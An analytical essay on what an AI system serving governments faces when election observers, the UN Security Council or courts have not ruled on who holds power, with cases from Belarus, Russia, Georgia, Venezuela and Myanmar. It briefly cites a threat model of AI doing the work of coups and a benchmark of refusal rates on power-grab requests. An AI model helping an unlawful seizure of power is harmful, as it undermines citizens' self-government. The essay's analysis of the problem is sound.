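# When no authority rules on who holds power legitimately: uninvited observers, vetoed resolutions, late courts and what an AI system should do

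## Who rules on whether power is legitimate, and what counts as silence

People often disagree about who holds power legitimately. They may dispute who won an election, whether a president may stay past the end of a term, or whether officers who have just taken the capital are now the government. To decide which side to take, they look to outside bodies such as election observers, the United Nations Security Council and constitutional courts. AI systems that work for governments face the same disputes, sometimes before any of those bodies has taken a position.

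Suppose both main candidates say they won a presidential election. Three weeks after the vote, the sitting president has signed a decree replacing the provincial governors, and an interior ministry official asks an AI system to write the dismissal letters, draw up a list of successors and plan the handover province by province. This is ordinary staff work if the president lawfully holds office and the decree is within his powers, but it helps him seize power if he lost and is removing people who might refuse to obey him. The request reads the same in both cases. No observers have reported, the Security Council has adopted no resolution and no court has ruled.

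The system could form its own view of who won, but its designers have reasons to distrust that view. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models the same requests for help with gaining power or taking it from someone else. Average refusal rates ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, so an official's chance of getting help would depend heavily on which model the ministry had bought. The models also leaned slightly towards helping others take power from the United States and against helping American users take power from others. In requests that set the US and its allies against China and its allies, swapping the two sides changed the raw refusal rate by at most 1.7 percentage points, though even a slight lean matters more in a system that answers millions of people. *PowerBench* counted refusals with the models' reasoning switched off, so it did not measure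 their considered judgments about legitimacy.

A model is also badly placed to investigate. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, gives reasons for Claude to be cautious before acting on its own judgment. Claude often sees only part of a situation, cannot always check what people tell it, and may be the target of a deception meant to provoke a harmful intervention. Its errors can also repeat across many conversations. It is also hard to find out whether a model judges well. *Judge AI* (2026) compared GPT with human judges on a single case and concluded that it might never be possible to know which had decided better. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) warns of "values laundering", in which a machine makes a contested political choice look like a neutral calculation.

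A published finding by an outside body avoids some of this, since anyone can check whether the system followed it. That is attractive because the stakes are high. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that advanced AI could do the work that coups have always needed many willing people to do. But a system that relies on outside bodies has no guidance when they have made no finding.

### What the three main arbiters may say

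An arbiter is a body whose findings others treat as a reason to accept or reject an election, a government or a seizure of power. A ruling is an arbiter's published finding on the dispute, whether or not it is legally binding. Silence is the absence of a ruling when someone has to act.

On this definition, a body is an arbiter because of how others treat its findings, though the body itself may claim much less. For example, the Office for Democratic Institutions and Human Rights (ODIHR) observes elections for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), whose participating states span Europe, Central Asia and North America. Those states promised in Copenhagen in 1990 to invite observers to their elections, and, according to the Security and Human Rights Monitor (2026), their leaders agreed later that year to set up the office that became ODIHR. Its observers assess how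 far an election met OSCE commitments, other international standards and the country's own law. They recommend improvements but do not name a winner. ODIHR's *Election Observation Handbook* (2010) states that its missions "do not validate, invalidate or certify the results of an election" and never comment on the political ramifications of a result. The office's director, Maria Telalian, said more broadly in a statement from ODIHR (2026), "Election observation is not a judgment on a country or its institutions." So a diplomat or an AI system that cites an ODIHR report as proof that a president is illegitimate draws an inference that ODIHR itself declines to draw.

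How much ODIHR publishes depends on the kind of team it sends. A full mission usually releases preliminary findings on the afternoon after the vote and a final report about two months after the process ends. An election assessment mission, typically about a dozen analysts who stay for two weeks, makes no statement right after the vote, and its final report contains no overall conclusion about whether the election met the commitments. Expert teams generally publish nothing. ODIHR can therefore have been in the country without issuing a ruling.

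The Security Council has far greater powers, but over a different subject, international peace and security. Fifteen states sit on it, five of them permanently (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under the United Nations Charter, member states give the Council primary responsibility for this subject and agree to carry out its decisions. According to the United Nations' *Peace and Security* page, it can determine that a threat to the peace or an act of aggression exists, recommend terms of settlement, impose sanctions and authorise force. It has no general power to recognise governments. The United Nations explains that only other states and governments can grant or withhold recognition, and that it is neither a state nor a government. The United Nations does have to decide whose delegates to seat. If someone questions whether a delegation comes from the government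 actually in power, the General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, decides by majority.

The Council can, however, endorse somebody else's recognition of a leader. It did so in The Gambia, where President Yahya Jammeh lost the election of 1 December 2016 and then refused to accept the result. Security Council Report's *UN Documents for The Gambia* shows the Council responding in three steps. A press statement on 10 December commended the peaceful and transparent vote, a more formal presidential statement on 21 December welcomed the decisions of a regional summit, and a resolution on 19 January 2017 endorsed the decisions of the West African bloc ECOWAS and the African Union to recognise Jammeh's opponent, Adama Barrow, as president. That is about as close as the Council comes to saying who governs a country. The resolution came seven weeks after the election and relied on the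 two regional bodies having already recognised Barrow.

A constitutional court comes nearest to answering the interior ministry official's question, because its judgment can bind the parties. In some countries judges can order a repeat vote where a successful challenge might change the outcome. But a court generally decides only the cases that somebody brings to it. The complainant must have the right to sue, meet the deadline and raise a question within the court's constitutional power. ODIHR warns its observers that this process can fail, for example when deadlines are too short to prepare a complaint or rules are too vague to tell which body to complain to.

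None of these bodies has a standing duty to say who rightfully governs, so some silence would remain even if every government welcomed observers and nobody cast a veto.

### Kinds of silence

The rest of the silence has particular causes. They need separate names because an AI system may have reason to respond differently to each.

- *Exclusion* is silence because the party to be judged kept the arbiter out. The United States did not invite the OSCE to observe its midterm elections of November 2026, the first federal elections without an invitation since the OSCE began observing there in 2002.
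- *Deadlock* is silence because the arbiter's own voting rules stopped it from deciding. A Security Council resolution with fourteen votes in favour fails if the one vote against comes from a permanent member.
- *Delay* is silence that ends with a ruling after the disputed act has taken effect. Romania held the second round of its repeat presidential election on 18 May 2025, and the final report, ODIHR's *Romania, Repeat Presidential Election, 4 and 18 May 2025* (2025), bears the date 28 October.
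- *Abstention* is silence because the arbiter was free to rule and declined. ODIHR sends a small team ahead of an election to assess what is needed, and that team may recommend that no observers go.
- A *missing arbiter* means that no body has the power to rule on the matter at all. ODIHR observes only in OSCE states, and a country elsewhere may have no court that can review a presidential result.
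- *Apparent silence* means that a ruling exists but the AI system does not know of it. A model whose training data stop in the summer of 2025 may hold plenty of text about the Romanian vote and nothing from the October report.

These categories are not always easy to tell apart. Suppose a government invites ODIHR but refuses to accredit some of its observers or bars them from part of the country. ODIHR may then decide not to deploy, since it treats accreditation and free movement as minimum conditions for credible observation. This counts as exclusion rather than abstention because the government's conduct caused it, even though ODIHR formally made the choice. Abstention also covers very different situations. ODIHR's advance team may advise against a mission because everyone trusts the elections and observers would add little, or because there is so little real competition that observing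 would be pointless.

The Romanian example also needs a qualification, because the October report was the full assessment. A full ODIHR mission normally publishes preliminary findings within a day of the vote. These count as a provisional ruling, because they usually appear before the official results are final and before anyone has decided the complaints. Whether there is silence therefore depends on the date of the request as well as on what the arbiter eventually does. There is nearly always silence on the evening of an election, and nobody should read much into it.

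Apparent silence is the only kind in which nothing has gone wrong with the arbiter. The AI system lacks information that a search may supply.

### What silence is not

An official who wants help has an obvious motive to say there has been no ruling when there has been an unfavourable one. On 20 January 2017 someone still taking orders from Jammeh could have told an AI system that the Gambian election remained in dispute. Jammeh did still dispute it, but the Security Council had endorsed his opponent's recognition the day before, and a ruling remains a ruling even if the loser rejects it. Likewise, a court that examines a challenge to an election and dismisses it on the merits has ruled against the challenger, though he may say that the courts did nothing.

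A ruling by a captured body, meaning one that the party under judgment controls, is harder to handle. *When Election Officials Become Fake Observers* (2026), published by the European Platform for Democratic Elections, a network of citizen observer groups, describes how this happens in election observation. Fake observers present themselves as election observers or experts but lack the independence, transparency or method that credible observation requires. Some lend credit to undemocratic elections. Others make unsupported claims of fraud about well-run ones, so a system that distrusted only praise would miss the second group. A captured body publishes findings, and its patron's supporters treat them as reasons. If that were enough to make it an arbiter, any government could end a silence by paying a body to publish findings. The "others" in the definition therefore have to include people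 who do not depend on the party under judgment, and the silence continues where only a captured body has ruled.

This returns some of the judgment to the AI system, which its designers hoped to avoid, but the judgment is at least narrower. Other people can check who paid for the observers' travel and whether the observers published a method. Sometimes this information will be missing. EPDE treats unknown financing or authorisation as a limit on the evidence, which seems right because an observer group can be obscure without being fake.

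Conflicting rulings pose a different problem, because there are too many findings. After Côte d'Ivoire's presidential election of 2010, the Independent Electoral Commission proclaimed Alassane Ouattara the winner. The country's Constitutional Council annulled votes in parts of the north and proclaimed the incumbent, Laurent Gbagbo, the winner. That December the members of the UN Security Council, citing ECOWAS's recognition of Ouattara, called on everyone to respect the outcome as the commission had proclaimed it. An AI system that treated this conflict as silence would ignore everything these bodies had found. It needs some way to rank them, and the ranking is not obvious, since the Security Council's members declined to follow the Constitutional Council, which had the strongest claim under national law.

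Two borderline cases are harder to fit to the definitions. In one, an arbiter voiced concern without making a finding on who won. On 10 August 2020, the day after a presidential election in Belarus that it had not observed, ODIHR (2020) said it was gravely concerned. Its spokeswoman had said before the vote that ODIHR would publish no conclusions about an election it was not watching, the broadcaster Belsat reported, and ODIHR largely kept to that on the conduct of the voting. It mentioned reports of serious misconduct and urged the authorities to publish honest results from every polling station. But it did make a finding on the policing, saying there was evidence of excessive force against overwhelmingly peaceful protests. An AI system asked that week to plan police operations against the protesters could have relied on that finding, but for a request that depended on the election result,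 it had only the concern of a well-informed source. ODIHR's criticism of the detention of would-be candidates falls somewhere in between, as a finding about the campaign but not about the count.

In the other case, an arbiter rules on procedure but not on the outcome. ODIHR does this in every report, since it assesses how an election was run and never certifies the result. Courts do it when they dismiss a complaint on technical grounds. Suppose that, in the interior ministry official's country, the constitutional court rejects the challenger's petition because it arrived a day late. The judges have ruled on the deadline, but nobody has examined the count. In most legal systems the declared result would then stand, and a lawyer would tell the official that the president holds office. This view has some merit, because deadlines exist so that disputes end. But by the definition, there is still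 silence on who won. Whether that silence matters depends on what the AI system requires before it helps. If it requires only that the legally declared president signed the decree, the court has answered the question. If it is supposed to help only a president who really won, the judgment gives it no new evidence, and a government that can set the deadlines can use them to keep the count from being examined.

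## Election observers who are not invited

A government can also prevent a full election observation mission by sending the invitation late. ODIHR enters a country only when the government invites it, and it needs about three months to prepare and carry out a full mission. If the invitation arrives three weeks before the vote, ODIHR cannot send a full mission, but the government can still truthfully say that it invited observers.

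### Why an invitation can come too late

The law professor Wolfgang Benedek investigated the disputed Belarusian election of 2020 for the OSCE. Benedek (2020), in *OSCE Rapporteur's Report under the Moscow Mechanism on Alleged Human Rights Violations*, explained how long each stage of a mission takes:

1. *Invitation.* The government invites ODIHR at least twelve weeks before election day.
2. *Needs assessment.* A small team spends about three days meeting people with a stake in the election. Within two weeks ODIHR reports whether it will send a mission, and of what kind.
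3. *Recruitment.* ODIHR asks OSCE states to lend it observers, which takes about a week.
4. *Long-term observation.* A core team of experts and a group of long-term observers arrive, the latter six to eight weeks before the vote. They follow the registration of candidates and the campaign.
5. *Election day.* Short-term observers arrive five days before the vote, watch the voting and counting, and leave two days afterwards.
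6. *Findings.* ODIHR publishes its preliminary findings and later its final report.

The twelve-week minimum allows for three days of meetings, two weeks for the report, a week of recruitment and eight weeks in the field, which add up to about eleven and a half weeks. If ODIHR has assessed the country within the past year, it can skip the needs assessment. The shorter minimum of seven weeks that Benedek cites covers a week of recruitment and six weeks in the field. ODIHR prefers to start much earlier and usually asks for four to six months' notice, according to Mchedlidze (2025). ODIHR's *Mid-term Congressional Elections, 6 November 2018* (2018) dates the needs assessment for that American vote to May.

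This timetable is somewhat flexible. In Hungary in 2026, 18 long-term observers were due to start work on 7 March, five weeks before the vote, according to European Interest's *ODIHR observation mission in Hungary for the 12 April elections*. ODIHR can also send a smaller team. It allows four to six weeks for a limited mission, which does not observe election day comprehensively, and two to three weeks for an election assessment mission, so three weeks' notice does not rule out an assessment. But an assessment mission reaches no overall conclusion, so accepting the late invitation would still leave the election mostly without a judgment from ODIHR. A late mission of any size would also arrive after officials had appointed election commissions and turned candidates away.

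### The promise to invite

In paragraph 8 of the 1990 Copenhagen Document, the participating states recognised that observers can improve an election. They promised to invite observers from any other participating state, and from appropriate private organisations, to their national elections. For elections below the national level, they promised only to facilitate similar access, as the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's *OSCE PA leaders criticize Belarus's failure to extend timely invitation* (2020) explains. Paragraph 8 does not mention ODIHR, which did not yet exist.

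In the Istanbul Document of 1999, OSCE states committed to inviting election observers from other participating states, from ODIHR and from the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly, a body of national legislators. According to Benedek, OSCE ministers reconfirmed the commitment in 2006.

Russia maintains that it can keep its promise without ODIHR. Six weeks before the presidential election of March 2024, Volgarev, Russia's deputy representative at the OSCE, told the other OSCE states that ODIHR had no exclusive right to observe elections and no authority to certify them (*On the reasons for the absence of the OSCE Office*, 2024). After the vote, he argued that Russia had fulfilled paragraph 8 in good faith by inviting other international bodies and some experts from OSCE states (*The Russian Federation's presidential election*, 2024).

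Volgarev's argument is partly correct. ODIHR itself says that it does not certify results, and paragraph 8 gives it no monopoly. But he relied on the Copenhagen text and omitted the Istanbul one, which names ODIHR. Paragraph 8 also weakens his argument because it covers observers from *any* participating state. Shekhovtsov and Sandul, in *Fake International Observers and Experts at Russia's Fraudulent 2024 "Presidential Election"*, report that Russia's election commission refused to invite its counterparts from countries on the government's list of "unfriendly states", which had grown to 49. A government that picks its observers from the remaining countries has not met the terms of paragraph 8.

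### Belarus in 2020 and 2025

On 8 May 2020 Belarus called a presidential election for 9 August. ODIHR had observed the parliamentary election there in November 2019, so it could have skipped the needs assessment, and an invitation by 21 June would have met the seven-week minimum. But the head of the election commission announced that Belarus would invite ODIHR only after candidate registration closed on 14 July.

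By then the authorities had completed much of what ODIHR wanted to observe. The commission had registered five candidates and rejected two prominent challengers, Viktor Babariko and Valery Tsapkalo. Local administrations had filled 5,723 precinct commissions, and citizen observers found members representing the opposition on only six of them. None of the 484 appeals over appointments to the commissions succeeded.

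On 15 July ODIHR (2020) announced that it would not observe the Belarusian presidential election. More than two months had passed since Belarus called the election, and ODIHR had already missed the formation of the commissions and the registration of candidates. The foreign ministry's spokesman responded the same day. According to the state news agency BelTA's report *MFA invites international observers to monitor Belarus presidential election* (2020), he said that invitations had now gone to ODIHR and two other organisations, and called ODIHR's decision "disappointing and unexpected". He argued that Belarus had always said it would wait for registration to close before inviting observers, and that ODIHR had sent teams of only a few experts to other countries during the pandemic.

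The spokesman was right that Belarus had announced its plan in advance. But ODIHR's director had publicly warned that the invitation needed to come in time, and Belarus had managed this the year before. It invited observers to the 2019 parliamentary election on 23 August, just over twelve weeks before the vote on 17 November. Benedek suspected that the delay in 2020 was deliberate, although the dates alone cannot establish a motive.

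Anyone checking the facts, including an AI system, therefore needs to know how long before the vote a government invited ODIHR, as well as whether it did. Belarus had done so by the evening of 15 July 2020, but that was only three and a half weeks before the vote.

ODIHR's *No election observation mission in Belarus due to lack of invitation* (2025), issued on 9 January, reported that months of contact with the Belarusian authorities had produced no invitation to observe the presidential election of 26 January 2025. The foreign ministry then said that it had sent one. On 17 January, nine days before the vote, ODIHR's spokeswoman replied that the invitation had come too late, according to Human Rights Defenders for Free Elections' *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Belarus invited the OSCE*. The ministry counted 456 accredited foreign observers from 49 countries. More than half of them, 240,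 came from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a bloc of former Soviet republics, and its bodies.

### Russia in 2021 and 2024

Russia did invite ODIHR to observe the September 2021 election to the State Duma, its lower house of parliament. After a needs assessment in May and June, ODIHR concluded that it needed 80 long-term and 420 short-term observers. The Russian authorities then limited it to 50 and the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly to 10, citing the pandemic. On 4 August both bodies called off their missions. In *No OSCE observers for Russian parliamentary elections following major limitations* (2021), ODIHR's director, Matteo Mecacci, said that an observer body must be able to decide for itself how many people it needs. ODIHR found no pandemic rule on entry or travel that would have prevented a full mission.

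Volgarev said instead that Russia had proposed a reasonable reduction and that ODIHR had answered with ultimatums, as he said it had in 2007 and 2008. ODIHR could have accepted the limit of fifty people, which is more than the 36 long-term observers it sent across the United States in 2018, and published a less ambitious assessment. Its silence still counts as exclusion because the government set the limit. If ODIHR accepted such limits, any host could shrink a mission until it saw very little and then cite its presence as proof of openness. But refusing the limit left Russian voters without an OSCE assessment.

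In September 2023, ODIHR began talks with Russia to fix dates for a needs assessment ahead of the 2024 election. On 29 January 2024, less than seven weeks before voting began, ODIHR's *Russian Federation flouts international commitments once again* (2024) confirmed that Russia had decided not to invite the OSCE. Volgarev said that an ODIHR mission had "no place" at the election.

In *International non-recognition of elections*, Shlyk (2024) treats these episodes as a progression in which governments first set conditions that observers could not accept, then invited them too late, and most recently refused outright. Alexander Shlyk ran ODIHR's election department from 2016 to 2021, so he has first-hand knowledge of the cases, but he now works for the Belarusian opposition leader Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya and is not neutral. The progression also looks less consistent after 2024, when Belarus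 went back to inviting ODIHR late. Unlike a refusal, a late invitation lets the government blame the observers for staying away.

### Who assessed these elections instead

When ODIHR cannot observe an election, other bodies may assess it instead. Under the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism, one participating state with the support of at least nine others can start an investigation into a serious threat to human rights or democracy in another participating state (OSCE, 2020). No consensus is necessary, so the country under investigation cannot block it.

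Seventeen states, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Poland, invoked the OSCE's Moscow Mechanism against Belarus on 17 September 2020. They chose Wolfgang Benedek from a list of experts. Belarus had the right to choose a second expert, who would have agreed with Benedek on a third, but it declined, so Benedek worked alone. The rules gave him 14 days from 1 October. Belarus also refused to arrange a visit. He interviewed people online, spoke to victims of police violence, read Belarusian laws and government websites, and checked more than 700 submissions against other sources.

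He concluded that the election had not been transparent, free or fair. He also considered massive and systematic human rights abuses, including torture, proven beyond doubt. According to the journalist Liechtenstein (2020), in *OSCE documents 'massive and systematic' human rights violations in Belarus*, he saw "overwhelming evidence" that the vote had been rigged. He urged Belarus to cancel the result and hold a new election, and he urged other states not to recognise the original result. ODIHR would not have made either recommendation, so by keeping it out, Belarus ended up with a harsher assessment than an ODIHR mission could have given.

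The evidence behind that assessment has limits. Benedek had two weeks to cover a mandate that ranged from election fraud to enforced disappearances. The submissions came from people who chose to write in, some of them after Tsikhanouskaya, the main challenger, had appealed for evidence. Because he worked remotely, Benedek could hear victims describe beatings but could not recount ballots, and he did not say who had won. ODIHR sent his report to the participating states on 29 October, and he presented it on 5 November. An ODIHR mission would have presented preliminary findings on 10 August, so anyone who had to act during the protests that month had neither those findings nor Benedek's report.

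Benedek's account of the vote relied heavily on domestic observers, whom the authorities had obstructed. Benedek cites reports that 86 observers were detained during the five days of early voting, which had an official turnout of 41.7%. Three citizen initiatives asked voters to photograph their ballots and compared the photographs with the official counts. They claimed to have found falsification at every third polling station. Shlyk notes that foreign governments that refused to recognise the 2020 result typically cited fraud reported by citizen observers. If Benedek's report, the citizen groups and the foreign governments agree, an AI system should not count them as three independent confirmations, because much of the evidence came from the same people.

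In Russia the main domestic source was Golos, a citizen observer movement. After the 2024 election it used statistical methods to estimate that at least 22 million of the votes for Vladimir Putin could be fraudulent, according to EPDE's *Russia's fraudulent March 15-17, 2024 presidential "election" validated by fake observers* (2024). Officially, he received about 76 million votes, or 87.3%. Subtracting 22 million from both his votes and the total still leaves him with about 83%. The estimate is therefore evidence of enormous fraud, but it does not show that anyone else won. Golos also made a broader objection, which no recount could settle, that the campaign had so little regard for constitutional standards that the vote was an "imitation" of an election.

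Parliamentary bodies also spoke, but in the best-documented cases they did so before anyone had voted. On 16 July 2020 the leaders of the OSCE Parliamentary Assembly's human rights committee criticised Belarus for not inviting observers, although their own assembly had already decided not to observe any elections until at least the autumn because of the pandemic. In October 2023 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that Russia no longer belonged to, went much further and called on member states to treat Putin as illegitimate once his current term ended. Shlyk explains that its argument rested on the removal of presidential term limits, which the assembly considered unlawful. This comes close to answering who rightfully governs, but it is not evidence about how the election was run, because the argument did not depend on the conduct of the vote.

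Russia invited observers of its own choosing instead. Its election commission said it had invited 1,115 international observers and experts from 129 countries, and official data showed 706 accredited observers. The commission published no list of names. Shekhovtsov and Sandul searched news reports and social media and identified 178 of the foreigners who took part as observers or experts. Most of the Europeans and Americans they found had previously supported Kremlin causes, for example by joining biased observation missions or visiting occupied parts of Ukraine. In the Russian media, these guests praised the turnout, calm and transparency of the voting.

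This method tends to find the people who spoke to Russian journalists, so the 178 may not represent the rest. The finding is still a reason not to treat the accredited observers as a substitute for ODIHR. An official could truthfully tell an AI system that 706 accredited observers had been present, but that would not show whether they were independent. The withheld list matters more, because outsiders cannot check the background of observers whose names they do not know.

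### Georgia, Russia and the United States since 2025

Georgia held local elections on 4 October 2025. OC Media's *Georgia will 'not burden' OSCE with observing October local elections* reports that the prime minister, Irakli Kobakhidze, first said the country would not invite ODIHR. In June the country's leaders argued that local elections lay outside ODIHR's remit, according to Kavkazsky Uzel's *OSCE observers refuse to attend municipal elections in Georgia*. The weaker wording of paragraph 8 on elections below the national level gives this argument some support, but Georgia had sent ODIHR timely invitations to five rounds of local elections between 2006 and 2021.

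*ODIHR Regrets Georgia's Decision Not to Invite Election Observers* (Mchedlidze, 2025) reported that ODIHR said on 7 July it could still come if Georgia sent a timely invitation. The twelve-week mark fell five days later. Civil.ge reported that Kobakhidze announced an invitation on 6 September, four weeks before the vote, and argued that there had been little to observe until then because the real campaign had begun only two weeks earlier. His argument leaves out the earlier stages that ODIHR also examines. On 9 September ODIHR ruled out a mission in *Invitation from Georgia less than a month before elections* (2025). As in Belarus in 2020, it still spoke about human rights. After violent protests followed the vote, its *OSCE human rights office calls on Georgian authorities to respect freedom* (2025) addressed the detention of peaceful protesters and pressure on civil society.

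Like ODIHR, the Council of Europe's congress of local and regional authorities did not observe the election. The Council's *Situation in Georgia* (2025) records that the congress received no invitation, for the first time in decades. Georgia's election commission nevertheless announced observers from 16 international organisations.

Russia did not invite the OSCE to observe its State Duma election of 18–20 September 2026, making it the third nationwide Russian election in a row without OSCE observers. The OSCE's human rights office, ODIHR, had tried for weeks to arrange a needs assessment and received no substantive response, according to its *Russian Federation continues to violate international commitments in a worrying pattern* (2026). Domestic observation had also weakened because the election-monitoring group Golos had dissolved under sustained pressure.

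Many other foreigners were invited. The election commission wrote to 12 international organisations and 103 countries, according to the legal news agency РАПСИ in *Представители более ста стран приглашены к наблюдению за выборами в ЕДГ* (2026). The speaker of the upper house invited parliamentarians from "friendly and neutral" states, among others, the government newspaper Российская газета reported in *Матвиенко пригласила иностранных наблюдателей на выборы в Госдуму* (2026). The ruling party had meanwhile announced a permanent network of international observers, to be built through agreements with foreign parties. EPDE's *Putin's Party to Institutionalize Fake Election Observation Ahead of 2026 Duma "Elections"* (2026) reports that the party was already finalising an agreement with the Serbian People's Party.

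The United States decided not to invite the OSCE to observe the 2026 midterms. OSCE observers had been present at 12 earlier federal elections, including the 2018 midterms during Donald Trump's first term. On 23 September ODIHR said the decision was not in line with the Copenhagen commitments. An invitation would not have guaranteed full access, because each American state decides whether international observers may enter its polling stations.

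The administration gave two reasons. A White House spokesperson said that American citizens would observe American elections (Heilprin, *White House defends excluding OSCE observers at U.S. midterms*, 2026). The first reason rejects foreign observation in principle, whereas Russia claimed to be keeping its promise with other foreign observers. A State Department official said that the OSCE should spend its limited resources where they would have the greatest impact (Hindustan Times, *US joins Russia, Belarus; Trump administration refuses international election observers for midterms*, 2026). ODIHR already uses a needs assessment to decide this. If resources had been the only concern, the administration could have sent the invitation and let ODIHR decide whether to send observers.

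## A Security Council blocked by the veto

A government can keep election observers out of its own country, but a permanent member of the Security Council can veto a Council ruling on any country, including itself.

### The voting rule

Under Article 27(3) of the UN Charter, every Council decision that is not procedural needs at least nine votes from the fifteen members, including the "concurring votes" of the permanent members. In practice, a vote against by any permanent member blocks the decision, but an abstention or absence does not.

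Two votes on 30 October 2026 illustrate both requirements. They concerned Western Sahara, a former Spanish colony that Morocco annexed in 1975. *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Lederer, 2026) reports that Russia vetoed an American draft that called autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty the only feasible solution. The Council then rejected a Russian draft to extend the UN peacekeeping mission there by a year. Only three members voted for it, so the United States did not need its veto. *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (UK government, 2015) explains that a permanent member's negative vote does not count as a veto if the draft lacks the required number of positive votes. A search of only the veto records would therefore miss the Russian draft.

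A mandate with an end date lapses unless the Council renews it, so with both drafts defeated, the mission's was due to expire the next day. The Council had deadlocked in the same way six weeks earlier over a panel of experts that monitored sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted to extend the panel and two abstained, but China and Russia voted against, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026).

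Article 27(3) also contains an exception that would matter if members followed it. A country that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on settling it peacefully under Chapter VI of the Charter, though not when it votes on coercive measures such as sanctions under Chapter VII. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), members complied eight times between 1946 and 1951 but have very rarely done so since 1960. In a Council debate in November 2025, nine countries from outside the Council called on members to respect the rule, but no Council member joined them. Reviving it would require agreement on what counts as a "dispute" and clarity about which chapter a draft falls under, which drafters sometimes leave vague so that more members can accept the text.

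### How often members use it, and on what

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) counts 320 vetoes on 265 proposals up to 7 April 2026, since several members can veto the same proposal. Adding the Iran and Western Sahara votes gives 323 vetoes on 267 proposals. The Soviet Union and Russia cast 158 of these, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 23 and France 18. France and the United Kingdom last used the veto in December 1989, when they joined the United States in blocking a proposal to condemn its invasion of Panama.

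Other totals differ slightly. The UN's *Security Council – Veto List*, kept by the Dag Hammarskjöld Library, omits two amendments on Ukraine that Russia vetoed in February 2025. Some counts include two vetoes cast in private meetings on the choice of a Secretary-General.

Few recent vetoes were about who governs a country. *Veto statistics adjusted to show votes on issues of international peace* (Sievers and Daws) sorts the vetoes from 2000 to September 2025 by subject. Nearly two-thirds of the blocked drafts, 37 of them, concerned either Syria or Israel and the Palestinians. Two arose from disputed presidential elections, in Zimbabwe in 2008 and Venezuela in 2019. None was a response to a coup, although soldiers seized power in Egypt, Mali, Myanmar, Niger and elsewhere during that period. Recorded vetoes therefore explain very little of the Council's silence about seizures of power. The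 rest must come from drafts that nobody put to the vote, from statements that avoided the question, or from a lack of interest.

### A vetoed draft: Ukraine in 2022

On 25 February 2022, the day after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven Council members voted for a draft resolution that deplored Russia's aggression. China, India and the United Arab Emirates abstained, and Russia vetoed it. Norway told the Council that Russia, as a party to the dispute, should have abstained.

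A vetoed draft leaves a good record, with a text, a list of votes and usually a speech from each side. If eleven members vote for a draft and one vetoes it, an AI system can report precisely what the eleven supported and which member blocked it. The veto is weak evidence about whether the eleven were right.

### A draft that nobody puts to the vote: Venezuela in 2026

Sponsors often drop a draft resolution because they expect a veto, or rewrite it until the objection disappears. Diplomats call this a "hidden" or "pocket" veto. Such vetoes are hard to document because members usually circulate a draft as an official Council document only when they expect it to pass. Security Council Report names Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan among the places where a threatened veto prevented meaningful action. It proposes that a think tank or university interview Council members and record who made each threat,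 in what setting and about what text. The accounts might still conflict, since a permanent member can deny making a threat.

The Council's meeting on Venezuela on 5 January 2026 may be an example. Two days earlier, American forces had seized President Nicolás Maduro and his wife and taken them out of the country, and President Trump had announced that the United States would "run the country" for the time being. Colombia, then a Council member, requested the meeting with support from China and Russia, according to Security Council Report's *Venezuela* (2026). Secretary-General Guterres (2026) called it "a grave time" in remarks that a senior UN official delivered for him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. allies and adversaries use U.N. meeting to critique Venezuela intervention* (2026) reported that both American allies and adversaries criticised the operation. But the United Nations (2026)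 summary described the members as "sharply divided" over Maduro's fate and what should happen next.

No permanent member vetoed a draft on Venezuela in the three months that followed. The only draft vetoed between late September 2025 and 7 April 2026 concerned the Strait of Hormuz. The United States would almost certainly have vetoed a draft condemning the seizure of Maduro, as it did the draft on Panama in 1989, so the likely sponsors had little reason to force a vote. But there would also be no recorded veto if most members had not wanted a resolution, and an outsider often cannot tell which explanation is right.

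Much of the criticism on 5 January was about whether the United States could lawfully remove a president by force. The seizure could be illegal even if Maduro had no right to the office. An official in Caracas would have needed to know whether he had been the lawful president, and the Council had already failed to settle that in February 2019, when China and Russia vetoed a draft resolution on his disputed re-election.

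### A weak statement: Myanmar in 2021

The Council can also issue press statements and presidential statements, which carry less weight than a decision. These need the consent of all fifteen members, so even an elected member can hold out for softer wording.

On 1 February 2021, Myanmar's army detained the country's elected leaders, including Aung San Suu Kyi, and declared a state of emergency. Three days later, the Security Council's members issued a press statement expressing deep concern and calling for the detainees' release. A presidential statement on 10 March condemned violence against peaceful protesters. Neither text called the takeover a coup or named the lawful government. The Council adopted its first resolution on the crisis on 21 December 2022, almost 23 months after the takeover, with China, India and Russia abstaining. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's list of vetoes includes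 only one on Myanmar, from January 2007, so someone looking only at vetoes might conclude that nothing had obstructed the Council.

Statements like these can still be useful. In March 2021, an AI system that was asked to draft detention orders for the ousted ministers could have pointed out that all fifteen Council members, including China and Russia, had called for their release. The statements would have helped much less if the new administration had asked it to draft a budget.

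### The case for the veto

The veto has a serious defence. Any member of the League of Nations Council could block action, and that rule led to gridlock. The League also faltered without the United States. At San Francisco in 1945, the great powers made the veto a condition of founding the United Nations because they would not accept a duty to act, possibly with their own armies, on a decision they had opposed. The American senator Tom Connally told delegates they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, and he tore up his own copy to make the point.

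The veto may also prevent wars between the permanent members, since each can stop the others from using the Council against its vital interests. Russia adds that the veto should push members to compromise. These arguments carry some weight in disputes about legitimacy. If nine members could declare a president illegitimate over a great power's objection, they could then authorise his removal, and that great power might defend him.

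But this defence justifies a veto over the use of force better than a veto over findings, because a resolution that only described an election as fraudulent would not send troops anywhere. At San Francisco, some states made a related objection to extending the veto to the peaceful settlement of disputes, but the great powers overruled them. The defence is weaker still when the permanent member is the accused, as Russia was in 2022. Critics also object that the veto contradicts the equality of states, preserves the balance of power of 1945, and has blocked action against mass atrocities.

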